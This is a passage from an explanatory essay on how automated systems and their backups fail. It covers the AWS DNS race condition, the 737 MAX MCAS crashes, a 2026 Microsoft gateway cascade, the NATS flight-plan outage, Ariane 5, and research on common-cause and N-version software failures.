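Several simple checks would have prevented this. The Enactor could have repeated its comparison right before each update. The clean-up could have checked whether a plan was in use before deleting it, instead of going by age alone. Or the system could have refused to publish an empty record. The last check is the most useful because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the race. As long as AWS offers DynamoDB in Virginia, a record with no addresses must be wrong.

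This is easier to see in hindsight. A rule against empty records would also need an exception for services that AWS really does shut down, but those cases are rare enough that a person could approve each one. After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said that before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protection against applying incorrect plans.

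### Twelve more hours

Engineers identified the DNS record as the source within 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 a.m. on 20 October, a little over two and a half hours after the disruption began. The disruption continued for about another 12 hours, until 2:20 p.m., while AWS dealt with the consequences.

The first was in EC2, which rents virtual servers to customers. A management program in EC2 keeps a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that the program controls that machine. It renews each lease every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 would not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

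When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases on all of these machines. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, making it longer. This overload sustained itself after its original cause was gone, and AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the overloaded machines, and by 5:28 they had restored every lease.

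EC2 could start servers again, but the system that sends each new server its network settings had a large backlog. Until 10:36 a.m., some new servers were running without a working network connection.

This led to a second case of automation acting on wrong data. AWS's Network Load Balancer service regularly runs health checks on its own machines and on the customers' servers behind them, and takes any that fail out of service. The checking system was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Checks on healthy equipment therefore alternately failed and passed, and the system repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. The extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity away from customers.

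AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, all the healthy equipment came back into service, and the connection errors stopped. The load balancers needed no other repair. A failed check on one server is good evidence that the server is broken, but when checks fail on many servers at once and then pass a moment later, the fault is more likely to be in the checking or in something that all the servers share.

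AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate customers because the system that holds their account information returned invalid data. For almost three hours, they could not open or read support cases. The site's designers had prepared for an outage of the account system by letting users in if no proper response came, but they had not prepared for it to return invalid data.

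Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, and Amazon's own video and music services had outages, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October for service to be restored, because Redshift's automation had tried to replace servers when EC2 could not supply new ones.

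AWS gave no figure for its customers' losses. The loss-rate rule fits only loosely here, because the original error was two actions that took moments. The harm grew with the minutes the record stayed empty and with the backlog that built up in that time, which took far longer to clear.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s whose flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

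The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the sensor showed a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, notes that MCAS was also meant to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS.

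With an accurate sensor, the loop corrects itself, because lowering the nose lowers the angle and MCAS stops. The replacement sensor on the left side of the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. At one point in the flight, the left sensor showed 18 degrees and the right one showed minus 3. No stabilizer movement that kept the aircraft flying could have brought the left reading down to normal.

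Pilots could move the stabilizer back with a switch on the control column, but this also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. KNKT's timeline shows 26 nose-down movements in the last six and a half minutes of the flight, about one every 15 seconds. The captain countered the first 21 and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet while the first officer searched the emergency checklists. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short. After four more activations, the stabilizer was so far out of position that the aircraft was descending at over 10,000 feet a minute even though he was pulling on the column with more than 90 pounds of force.

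The loss-rate rule doesn't work for this case because it assumes that losses add up. They did at Knight, where stopping the system after 20 minutes would have saved about half the money. Here, the first 21 activations did no lasting harm and the last few destroyed the aircraft. When damage has a threshold like this, the average loss per action is of little use, and the outcome depends on whether someone intervenes in time.

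The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same bad sensor, from Denpasar to Jakarta, and MCAS had activated repeatedly. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds the pilots recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself and switched off its electric motor. They landed safely. They had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before take-off, which may have helped. But their report did not mention switching off the motor, so the next crew started without that information.

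### Three seconds

Boeing's safety analysis depended on pilots doing this quickly. Following guidance from the FAA, which certifies aircraft, the company assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds and fully correct each unwanted movement. It therefore rated an unintended activation as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and a major rating did not require the detailed analysis that looks for single points of failure. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but concluded that they were no worse than one, since the crew would correct each as it happened.

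The pilots on both Lion Air flights did pull back on the column within about three seconds. But they were dealing with several alarms, including a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They either took minutes to understand the problem or never did. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that neither crew behaved as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

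Boeing could also argue that the fault was rare. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the 737 fleet had recorded 25 false or unexpected stall warnings around take-off, or about one every 10 million hours, mostly from failures of this sensor. On earlier 737s, which did not have MCAS, a bad sensor could shake the control column and disrupt the instruments. On the MAX, the same reading could also move the stabilizer. A reliability record from a time when a fault caused a false alarm is weak evidence that the sensor is good enough to control part of the aircraft.

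Every MAX had a second sensor on the other side, so the aircraft had the information needed to catch the error. The flight recorder shows the 21-degree difference while the aircraft was still accelerating along the runway. But the software read only one sensor per flight, alternating between left and right, so it never compared them. Boeing had designed a cockpit message, "AOA DISAGREE", to appear on every MAX when the two sensors differed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered this software error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next software update. KNKT thought that if the message had appeared on the flight from Denpasar, it would probably have led the mechanics to the faulty sensor before the next flight.

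Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November 2018 emphasising the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian 302 faced four nose-down movements they had not commanded, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). The false reading had a different cause this time. The NTSB (2023) concluded that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, the part that turns with the airflow.

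Investigators disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and American and French authorities sharply criticised it for this, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). But France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about how MCAS contributed and objected mainly to the analysis of the crew's performance. KNKT listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including poor communication in the cockpit and incomplete maintenance records. Better flying might have saved either aircraft, as the flight from Denpasar suggests, but that does little to excuse a design that needed good flying to survive the failure of one sensor.

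### When the right reading is unknown

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. If their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS does not activate, and a message alerts the pilots. Comparing two sensors can reveal an error but not which sensor is wrong, so the software does not choose between them. MCAS can stay off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

Doing nothing is a worse option for AWS's health checks, because a load balancer that ignores failed checks will keep sending customers to dead machines if a data centre has really lost power. AWS instead limited how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. Boeing's MCAS, in addition to comparing the two sensors, now moves the stabilizer only once for each high reading. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong reading even when no check detects the error, as when both sensors give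 the same false value. They also make the response slower or weaker when the alarming data is true.

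## Recovery systems that spread a fault

A load balancer that removes too many machines at once can do more harm than the original faults, because the remaining machines must take on the extra work. If they have little spare capacity or contain the same defect, they fail too, and their work moves to even fewer machines. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each failed part adds load or bad input to those still working. On 12 and 13 November 2026, a cascade turned a defect in one kind of Microsoft server into a worldwide outage of nearly 24 hours.

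### A defect that needed large machines

Outlook connects to a mailbox through a gateway, a server that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix written for these gateways, and the fix introduced a defect called lock contention.

A lock lets only one task at a time use something that many tasks share, such as a list of open connections. Tasks hardly wait when few of them need the lock, but when many do, they queue for it, like shop workers sharing the only key to a stockroom. This queueing is called lock contention, and adding more tasks makes it worse.

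How much the lock matters depends on how many processor cores the server has. Suppose each request needs 20 milliseconds of work from one core and holds the lock for 1 of them. The lock limits the server to 1,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A server with 16 cores runs out of processing power at 800 requests a second, so it never reaches that limit. A server with 64 cores has the power to handle 3,200, but the lock holds it to 1,000, and any requests above that rate queue up.

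These numbers are invented, but they show how Microsoft's load tests, run mostly on machines with fewer cores, could miss the defect. The test traffic also differed from what the gateways later received. As requests pile up, each one takes up memory, and waiting tasks can waste processor time by repeatedly checking whether the lock is free. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the newer servers ran out of processor time and memory and stopped responding.

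Microsoft released the fix in stages. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that the update reached the whole world over several weeks with no observed problems. The staged release didn't reveal the fault for the same reason that Google's didn't in 2025.

### Three ordinary conditions

By 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems, built differently, so that many services can move to one when the other has trouble. At 01:07 UTC that day, an automated system moved Teams from the alternative gateway to the primary one, which also serves Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Such moves are routine, and nothing went visibly wrong for 15 hours. Then North American traffic peaked, and users began losing service at 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York),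 according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

If a fraction f of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its usual load. The load rises slowly at first and then very steeply. With 14% of the servers missing, it increases by about 16%. With 80% missing, it is five times the usual load, and with 90% missing, it is ten times.

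A well-run service should tolerate an increase of 16%, and Lamanna said that Microsoft had enough spare capacity. The servers' nominal capacity could have been sufficient even if they were close to collapse. For example, if 100 gateway servers are each built to handle 100 units of traffic and 6,000 units arrive at peak, each server carries 60. Without 14 of them, the other 86 carry about 70 each, and another 600 units of Teams traffic brings that to just under 77. Judged by nominal capacity, the service could lose another 20 servers before the rest were full.

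Now suppose that the defect makes a server freeze when its load exceeds 77 units. The service then needs all 86 servers. As soon as one stops, the load on each of the others rises to 77.6 units, and they start to fail too.

Microsoft's traffic managers steered users away from the servers that had stopped, and the extra traffic exposed the same defect on the servers that received it. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Redirection normally keeps a service running through a fault, as Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) points out. It works well when a disk breaks, because the neighbouring machines have good disks. When load triggers the fault, redirection makes the neighbouring machines more likely to fail too.

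In the imaginary fleet, the service could have survived the loss of the first server by turning away fewer than 1% of its users, since 85 servers can carry 6,545 of the 6,600 units. By the tenth loss, it would have had to turn away about 11%. This practice, called load shedding, affects the fewest users in the first minutes, when the problem still looks too small to justify refusing anyone. It depends on knowing how much load a server can handle, and the defect had made Microsoft's estimate wrong.

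Microsoft had a milder problem of this kind five months earlier, on 1 June. It explained in *MO1329260* (2026), a notice to customers, that a configuration change had required a failover of the service where people manage their sign-in settings. As European traffic rose to its morning peak, the service ran short of processor time and memory, and some users had trouble for four hours. The incident showed that a service can look healthy after a failover until the next busy period, but it gave no hint of the July defect because the software was different and the damage was small.

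### Boundaries that let the overload through

Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units across several regions, and the partitions between them should have stopped faults from spreading. Lamanna said the partitions failed "due to a separate issue" but did not describe it, iTnews reported. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), which draws on the final report, says that traffic went to healthy servers worldwide and that a containment mechanism failed to stop the problem from spreading with it.

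When the outage began, it was late afternoon in London and past one in the morning in Tokyo. The servers for those cities also had the July defect, but probably not enough local traffic to expose it. If a working boundary had kept North America's overflow in North America, users there would still have lost their email, perhaps a little sooner, but most users elsewhere would probably have kept theirs. Instead, the outage ran through the whole Asian working day and into the next European one. International Business Times Australia reported problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals and trouble in Singapore's court systems.

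Boundaries that contain a fault also limit failover. A region with idle servers can take over work from a neighbouring region only if traffic can pass between them, and an overload can spread by the same route. A cap on traffic between regions would keep some of the benefit of failover, but it would leave some users without service while machines elsewhere stand idle. Microsoft has said it will make its failure zones smaller and change how it distributes traffic, although 365Fanatic notes that the planned work runs into 2027 and that some of it has no date.

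Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps recovered before Exchange Online because they could move off the failing gateway. The same ability to move had brought Teams onto that gateway. Exchange Online could not move, so its users had to wait for Microsoft to repair the servers.

### Why restarted servers failed again

At 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, Microsoft found that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a spike in traffic. Restarting servers didn't help at first, because the waiting traffic overloaded each one as soon as it came back online.

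In the imaginary fleet, with 80 of the 100 servers down, each of the 20 remaining servers must handle 330 units, five times its load when the whole fleet is running. If engineers restart ten, each of the 30 must handle 220 units, nearly three times what a server with the defect can handle, and they all fail. Restarting 40 would not be enough either. The service needs 86 servers working at once, or 66 if engineers remove the defect first. The real situation may well have been worse, because mail programs that cannot connect keep trying, which adds to the traffic.

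The engineers therefore had to bring servers back in large groups, or keep traffic away until enough were ready. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for a failure this broad. According to iTnews, the engineers repaired large blocks of servers together, in some cases more than half a region. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that they restarted the repaired servers and then restored traffic gradually.

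According to El Cronista, engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it to get it out of its failed state, install the repair, restart it again so that the repair took effect, and return it to the pool. This was simpler than deleting CrowdStrike's file by hand in safe mode, but slower than a plain restart.

The engineers also had to write the repair before they could install it. Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change include rollback, feature flags and "flighting", its word for releasing a change to one group after another. Lamanna said that none of these could quickly reverse a defect several months old. The likely reason is that restoring the software from before the July fix would also have removed all later changes, possibly including security patches. The engineers instead wrote an update that returned only the connection-handling code to its earlier state. They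 had installed it on part of the capacity by 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after users lost service, and the last users got their email back at 16:10.

The habit of suspecting the latest change misled Knight Capital's technicians in 2012, and it was of limited use at Microsoft too. The latest changes there were the Teams move and the missing capacity, and neither would have caused harm without the defect.

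### How Microsoft's account changed

Microsoft gave three slightly different explanations for the outage. In the first, a post on X, it said the incident was "introduced by an issue during an earlier network capacity upgrade" and had surfaced after a recent network change. In its preliminary report of 15 November, it traced the outage to the July fix. A first explanation given while a company is still repairing its servers may understandably be vague or mistaken, so outsiders should give it little weight.

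The preliminary account also attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue the previous day, but Microsoft's final report of 20 November attributed it to planned maintenance. Both could be partly true, since Lamanna had said that routine maintenance was already returning the servers to use. Microsoft would be more to blame if the cause was planned maintenance, because someone could have asked in advance whether the servers would be back before the next busy period or whether the Teams move should wait.

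The accounts also differ on the share of servers that failed. Lamanna wrote that more than 80% of servers were unresponsive at the worst point, which readers took to mean the whole gateway. El Cronista, summarizing the final report, gave the figure as more than 80% of the servers in North America. If the narrower figure is right, the fivefold increase in load would apply only to North America, and only if no traffic had left the region. Traffic did leave, which reduced the load there and raised it elsewhere.

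Reports also conflict on whether any email was lost. Windows Central wrote that none was, and El Cronista that Microsoft had found no business messages permanently lost. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), relaying the technology site Neowin, says that, according to the same final report, some messages never reached their recipients.

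The way email works may reconcile these statements. A mail server that cannot deliver a message keeps trying for a set time, then returns the message to the sender with a notice. A bounced message has not reached its recipient, but the sender still has it and knows that delivery failed. During the outage, Microsoft extended the time Exchange Online keeps trying from 24 hours to 48. The loss of service lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so a message sent at the start was ten minutes from the old limit when service returned, with a large backlog still to clear. Microsoft couldn't extend the limits on other organisations' mail servers, and some of those may have stopped retrying sooner.

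### Overload that outlasts its cause

Microsoft's servers were in what computer scientists call a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem using simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

The simplest cause is the retry. Suppose a database can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. A program that gets no answer within one second sends its request once more. A faulty cable then cuts the database off for ten seconds, so every request fails and every program tries again. When the cable works again, the database receives 80 new requests a second and 80 repeats, or 160 in all.

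The database can answer only 100 of the 160 requests, so a queue forms. Once the wait is longer than a second, each request times out before the database gets to it. The database then runs at full capacity, but almost none of its answers can be used. Since new requests also fail, the programs keep retrying them and the load stays at 160. The service stays down even though the cable is working and the number of users hasn't grown.

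More generally, let C be the number of requests the service can answer each second, L the number of new requests it receives each second, and r the number of times a program repeats a failed request. An overload can sustain itself when L × (1 + r) is greater than C. In the example, C is 100 and r is 1, so the service is safe only while it gets fewer than 50 new requests a second. Between 50 and 100 it works normally, but a short interruption can push it into an overload that does not end by itself. Bronson and colleagues call this range vulnerable and observe that operators often choose to run there because it makes better use of the equipment. To be safe at 80 new requests a second, the operator would need a database that could answer 160, and would pay for twice the capacity used on an ordinary day.

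The formula also shows why recovery is difficult. The database handled 80 requests a second without trouble all morning, but to end the overload, its operators have to bring new requests below 50 a second or stop the retries. They may have to turn away users while the service is already failing.

Besides retries, the way software reuses connections can spread a fault. At Facebook, traffic between caches and databases kept overloading one of several parallel network links while the others had room. The software kept a pool of open connections, each tied to one link, and reused whichever had finished its work most recently. When it sent a burst of queries over many connections at once, those on the congested link finished last, so the software chose them first for the next queries and sent even more traffic to that link. Changing the rule for choosing connections fixed the problem, but adding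 capacity would not have.

Bronson and colleagues argue that people usually blame the trigger for such an outage, but that the true root cause is the effect that keeps the overload going. This is persuasive as advice to engineers, because a faulty cable, a slow disk or a burst of traffic could each have started the outage in the database example, and replacing the cable would leave the service as fragile as before. The argument is less persuasive as a general account of blame, because some triggers are serious mistakes.

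Huang, Magnusson and colleagues then searched public incident reports to find out how common the pattern is. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), they analysed 22 cases at 11 organisations and concluded that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were of this kind. They sorted the triggers into those that raise the load and those that reduce capacity. The effects that sustain an overload fall into the same two groups, since some create more work, as retries do, and others slow the machines down. These figures are good evidence that many of the worst overloads sustain themselves, but companies tend to publish reports only on their worst outages, so we can learn little from them about how often small overloads do.

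Microsoft's outage had both sorts of trigger, the Teams traffic and the missing servers, and it continued after at least part of them had gone. Teams could stop using the gateway. Exchange Online was still down at 07:20 UTC, when the repair reached the first servers, although it was 2:20 a.m. in New York and North American demand must have been far below its peak.

The defect was still in the servers, so it was more than a passing trigger, and a server that had seized up needed a restart however little traffic there was. Both the defect and the waiting traffic therefore sustained the outage, because the defect disabled servers and the traffic disabled them again when they came back. AWS's trouble with expired leases in October 2025 is a clearer example of a failure that outlasts its trigger, because the database was already available again.

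### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

While Microsoft was still repairing its gateways, messages from two sites flooded the network that connects the FAA's air traffic control sites. The overload disrupted 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft flying between airports.

Two sites can do this because routers in a network depend on messages from each other about which routes are open. These messages help the network recover from damage, such as a cut cable, by letting traffic go around it. But each router has to process the messages and may pass them on, so one router can burden all the others.

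The ARPANET, an early computer network, collapsed in this way for several hours on 27 October 1980, as Rosen explained in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981). Each status message carried a number so that machines could tell which of two messages was newer, and the numbers started again from zero after 63, like the hours on a clock. A hardware fault corrupted some messages from one machine, and three versions began to circulate with the numbers 8, 40 and 44. Under the rule for comparing them, 40 was newer than 8, 44 was newer than 40, and 8 was newer than 44. Every machine therefore kept accepting each version as newer and passing it on, which left little time for anything else. Because healthy machines were also passing the messages on, the flood could continue without the faulty one.

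Blocking the two sites was enough to stabilise the FAA's network, so the flood apparently needed its source to continue. Microsoft's outage differed in that removing the Teams traffic was not enough to end it.

The FAA also had an established way to reduce the load on its controllers. A ground stop holds aircraft at the gate, where they can wait safely, so that controllers with impaired equipment have fewer new flights to handle. Passengers faced more than four hours of halted departures. Microsoft had no equally orderly way to make millions of mail programs wait.

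L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, blamed the flood on incompatible routers. This explanation seems incomplete, because 68 routers of the same model were already running on the network without trouble. The model is therefore unlikely to fail in most installations, but it could still fail occasionally. If one installation in 50 failed at random, 68 in a row would still work about a quarter of the time. The fault may also need a particular setting, software version or neighbouring device that the earlier installations did not have, just as CrowdStrike's defect needed a specific pattern in field 21.

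That reading would fit the manufacturer's statement that its equipment worked as configured. But "incompatible" and "as configured" don't identify the setting or message that started the flood, so the good record of the other routers offers only limited reassurance.

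## Why backup systems fail at the same moment

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the computer that prepares flight plans for British controllers, and within about 20 seconds it had stopped the backup too. By contrast, it took a flood of messages to disrupt American air traffic control in November 2026.

### Two places called DVL

Airlines describe each route as a list of waypoints, named points on the map. Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and sends the route to the countries that need it. At NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, a program then picks out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and passes it to the controllers.

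That morning the program received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they appeared in Eurocontrol's longer version of the plan but not in the airline's original. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan included a DVL, so the program accepted it, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before reaching Britain.

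The program calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before it arrived. The designers had wanted the program to stop rather than give controllers corrupt data, so it disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same search and disconnected itself too.

The main and backup computers had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. But they ran the same software on identical hardware. NATS and the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware faults and broken connections. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a flight plan that had already stopped the main computer.

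Restarting the computers did not help. The system that delivers flight plans keeps each one in its queue until the program confirms that it has processed the plan. The program stopped before it could confirm the Paris plan, so it received the same plan and stopped again whenever engineers reconnected it. More than four hours passed before NATS called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft. The supplier estimates that it then took less than half an hour to find the solution, which was to move that plan out of the queue.

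Meanwhile NATS staff entered flight data by hand. They could handle about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 for the computer at a typical busy time, so NATS had to restrict flights severely. The most important purpose of the manual backup was safety, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, according to Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

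NATS had asked for a program that could handle duplicate names, but the supplier left out the necessary code. Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have found the problem before the program went into service. The problem arose only with an unusual combination of route and waypoints, and none of the more than 15 million plans the system had already processed contained one.

That record is weaker than it sounds, because any of the 15 million plans processed before the program was rewritten in 2021 went through a safer version. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it had the same omission, but also a separate check that would have detected that the result was invalid. The program would then have sent the Paris plan to staff and carried on with the others. The supplier left this check out of the rewrite, and NATS had not known that the check existed.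 A backup running the 2018 version would probably have kept working when it received the Paris plan, although it would have lacked the airspace changes that prompted the rewrite.

NATS defended the decision to shut down. The program could not determine whether one flight plan was bad or many were, so stopping and raising an alarm seemed safest. The panel still thought the designers should have provided a way to set a bad plan aside.

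### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, in much the same way. It carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its angle and movement. One was active and the other was ready to take over.

The software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. It included a routine that was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards. This routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down as its specification required.

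*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) reports that the rocket's backup unit stopped one data cycle, or 72 milliseconds, before the active unit. The flight computer therefore had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If one unit fails at random, shutting it down is sensible because the other is probably fine. Here, that rule shut down what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The board recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until they have shown it to be correct by the best available methods.

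### The beta-factor model

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, notes that the nuclear industry did much of the early work on failures like these. The beta-factor model, a simple method from this field, divides each unit's failures into those that affect that unit alone and those from causes that disable both units together.

Let Q be the probability that one unit fails, and let b (for beta) be the share of its failures that come from shared causes. Then, approximately:

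probability that both fail = ((1 − b)Q)² + bQ

The first term is the chance that two separate faults happen to coincide. The second is the chance of one shared fault.

Suppose each unit fails one time in a thousand, so Q is 0.001, and a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, so b is 0.1. The first term is 0.0009 squared, or 0.00000081, and the second is 0.0001. The pair fails about once in 10,000 times, which is about a hundred times as often as the once in a million expected if the units failed independently.

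Adding a third unit would make separate faults in every unit even less likely, but the shared cause would still disable all three, so the total chance of failure would stay at about 0.0001.

For two computers that run the same program on the same input, b is roughly the share of failures that come from software. The example above could describe a computer with a hardware failure probability of 0.0009 and a software failure probability of 0.0001. If new hardware fails a tenth as often, each computer fails about a fifth as often, but the probability that both fail together stays at about 0.0001. As hardware improves, identical backups protect against a smaller share of failures.

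This treatment is slightly too pessimistic, because some software faults affect only one copy, such as those that depend on exact timing. The larger difficulty is estimating b. Engineers can estimate it for valves and pumps from long records of failures. For NATS's program, 15 million successful plans gave very little evidence about the chance that an unfamiliar one would stop both computers.

### Different programs and hard inputs

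An obvious way to keep a backup from failing with the main system is to write its program separately. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, extends this idea to several teams, who each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a wrong one.

Backup versions of a program work very well if they fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they generally won't, even if the teams writing them never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and the versions tend to fail on the same hard ones, just as two students who prepare for an exam separately are still likely to get the same difficult questions wrong.

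In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs gives:

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer for independent programs. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely. (Insurers face similar mathematics when many of their customers depend on one supplier.)

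Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and that the other 99% cause no failures. A single program's average failure rate is then 0.5%, or 0.005. The table shows what happens when the owner adds backup programs.

| | If failures were independent | With hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Both of two programs fail | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 0.000075 | 0.005 |

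If failures were independent, both programs would fail together 200 times less often than one program fails alone. Instead, a joint failure is half as likely as a single one. The variance, 0.002475, accounts for almost all of the probability of joint failure. Using three programs with a majority vote is no better than using one, because the majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, voting would be worse than using one program.

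Such hard inputs are probably unusual. Eckhardt and Lee thought it more realistic that any one input would cause only a small share of programs to fail. In their main example, where that share never exceeds 10%, a vote among five versions fails about 100 times less often than a single version. If versions failed independently, the vote would fail more than 100,000 times less often. They had to make up those shares for the example because hardly anyone had measured them.

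### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, to write the same program. It had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

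Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand.

But the failures came together far too often:

| Programs that failed on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
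| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If each program had failed just as often but independently of the others, the expected number would have been about 126. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, where the expected number would have been less than one.

Collusion is unlikely to explain the shared failures, because many of them involved programs from opposite sides of the country. One Californian program failed 97 tests, and one Virginian program failed 94 of the same tests, so the second would have been almost useless as a backup for the first.

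Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked them which parts of the problem were hardest.

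The experiment had limits, since the programmers were students, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson pointed out that most of the students would soon be professionals, and that the most experienced real-time programmer among them had made several of the common mistakes. But they accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently, but it does not show how far from independence the programs in a different system will be.

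### Diversity still helps

Critics took the experiment as an attack on N-version programming, and the two researchers later complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described the work inaccurately. The original paper advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but it also said the result did not mean the method "does not work or should never be used".

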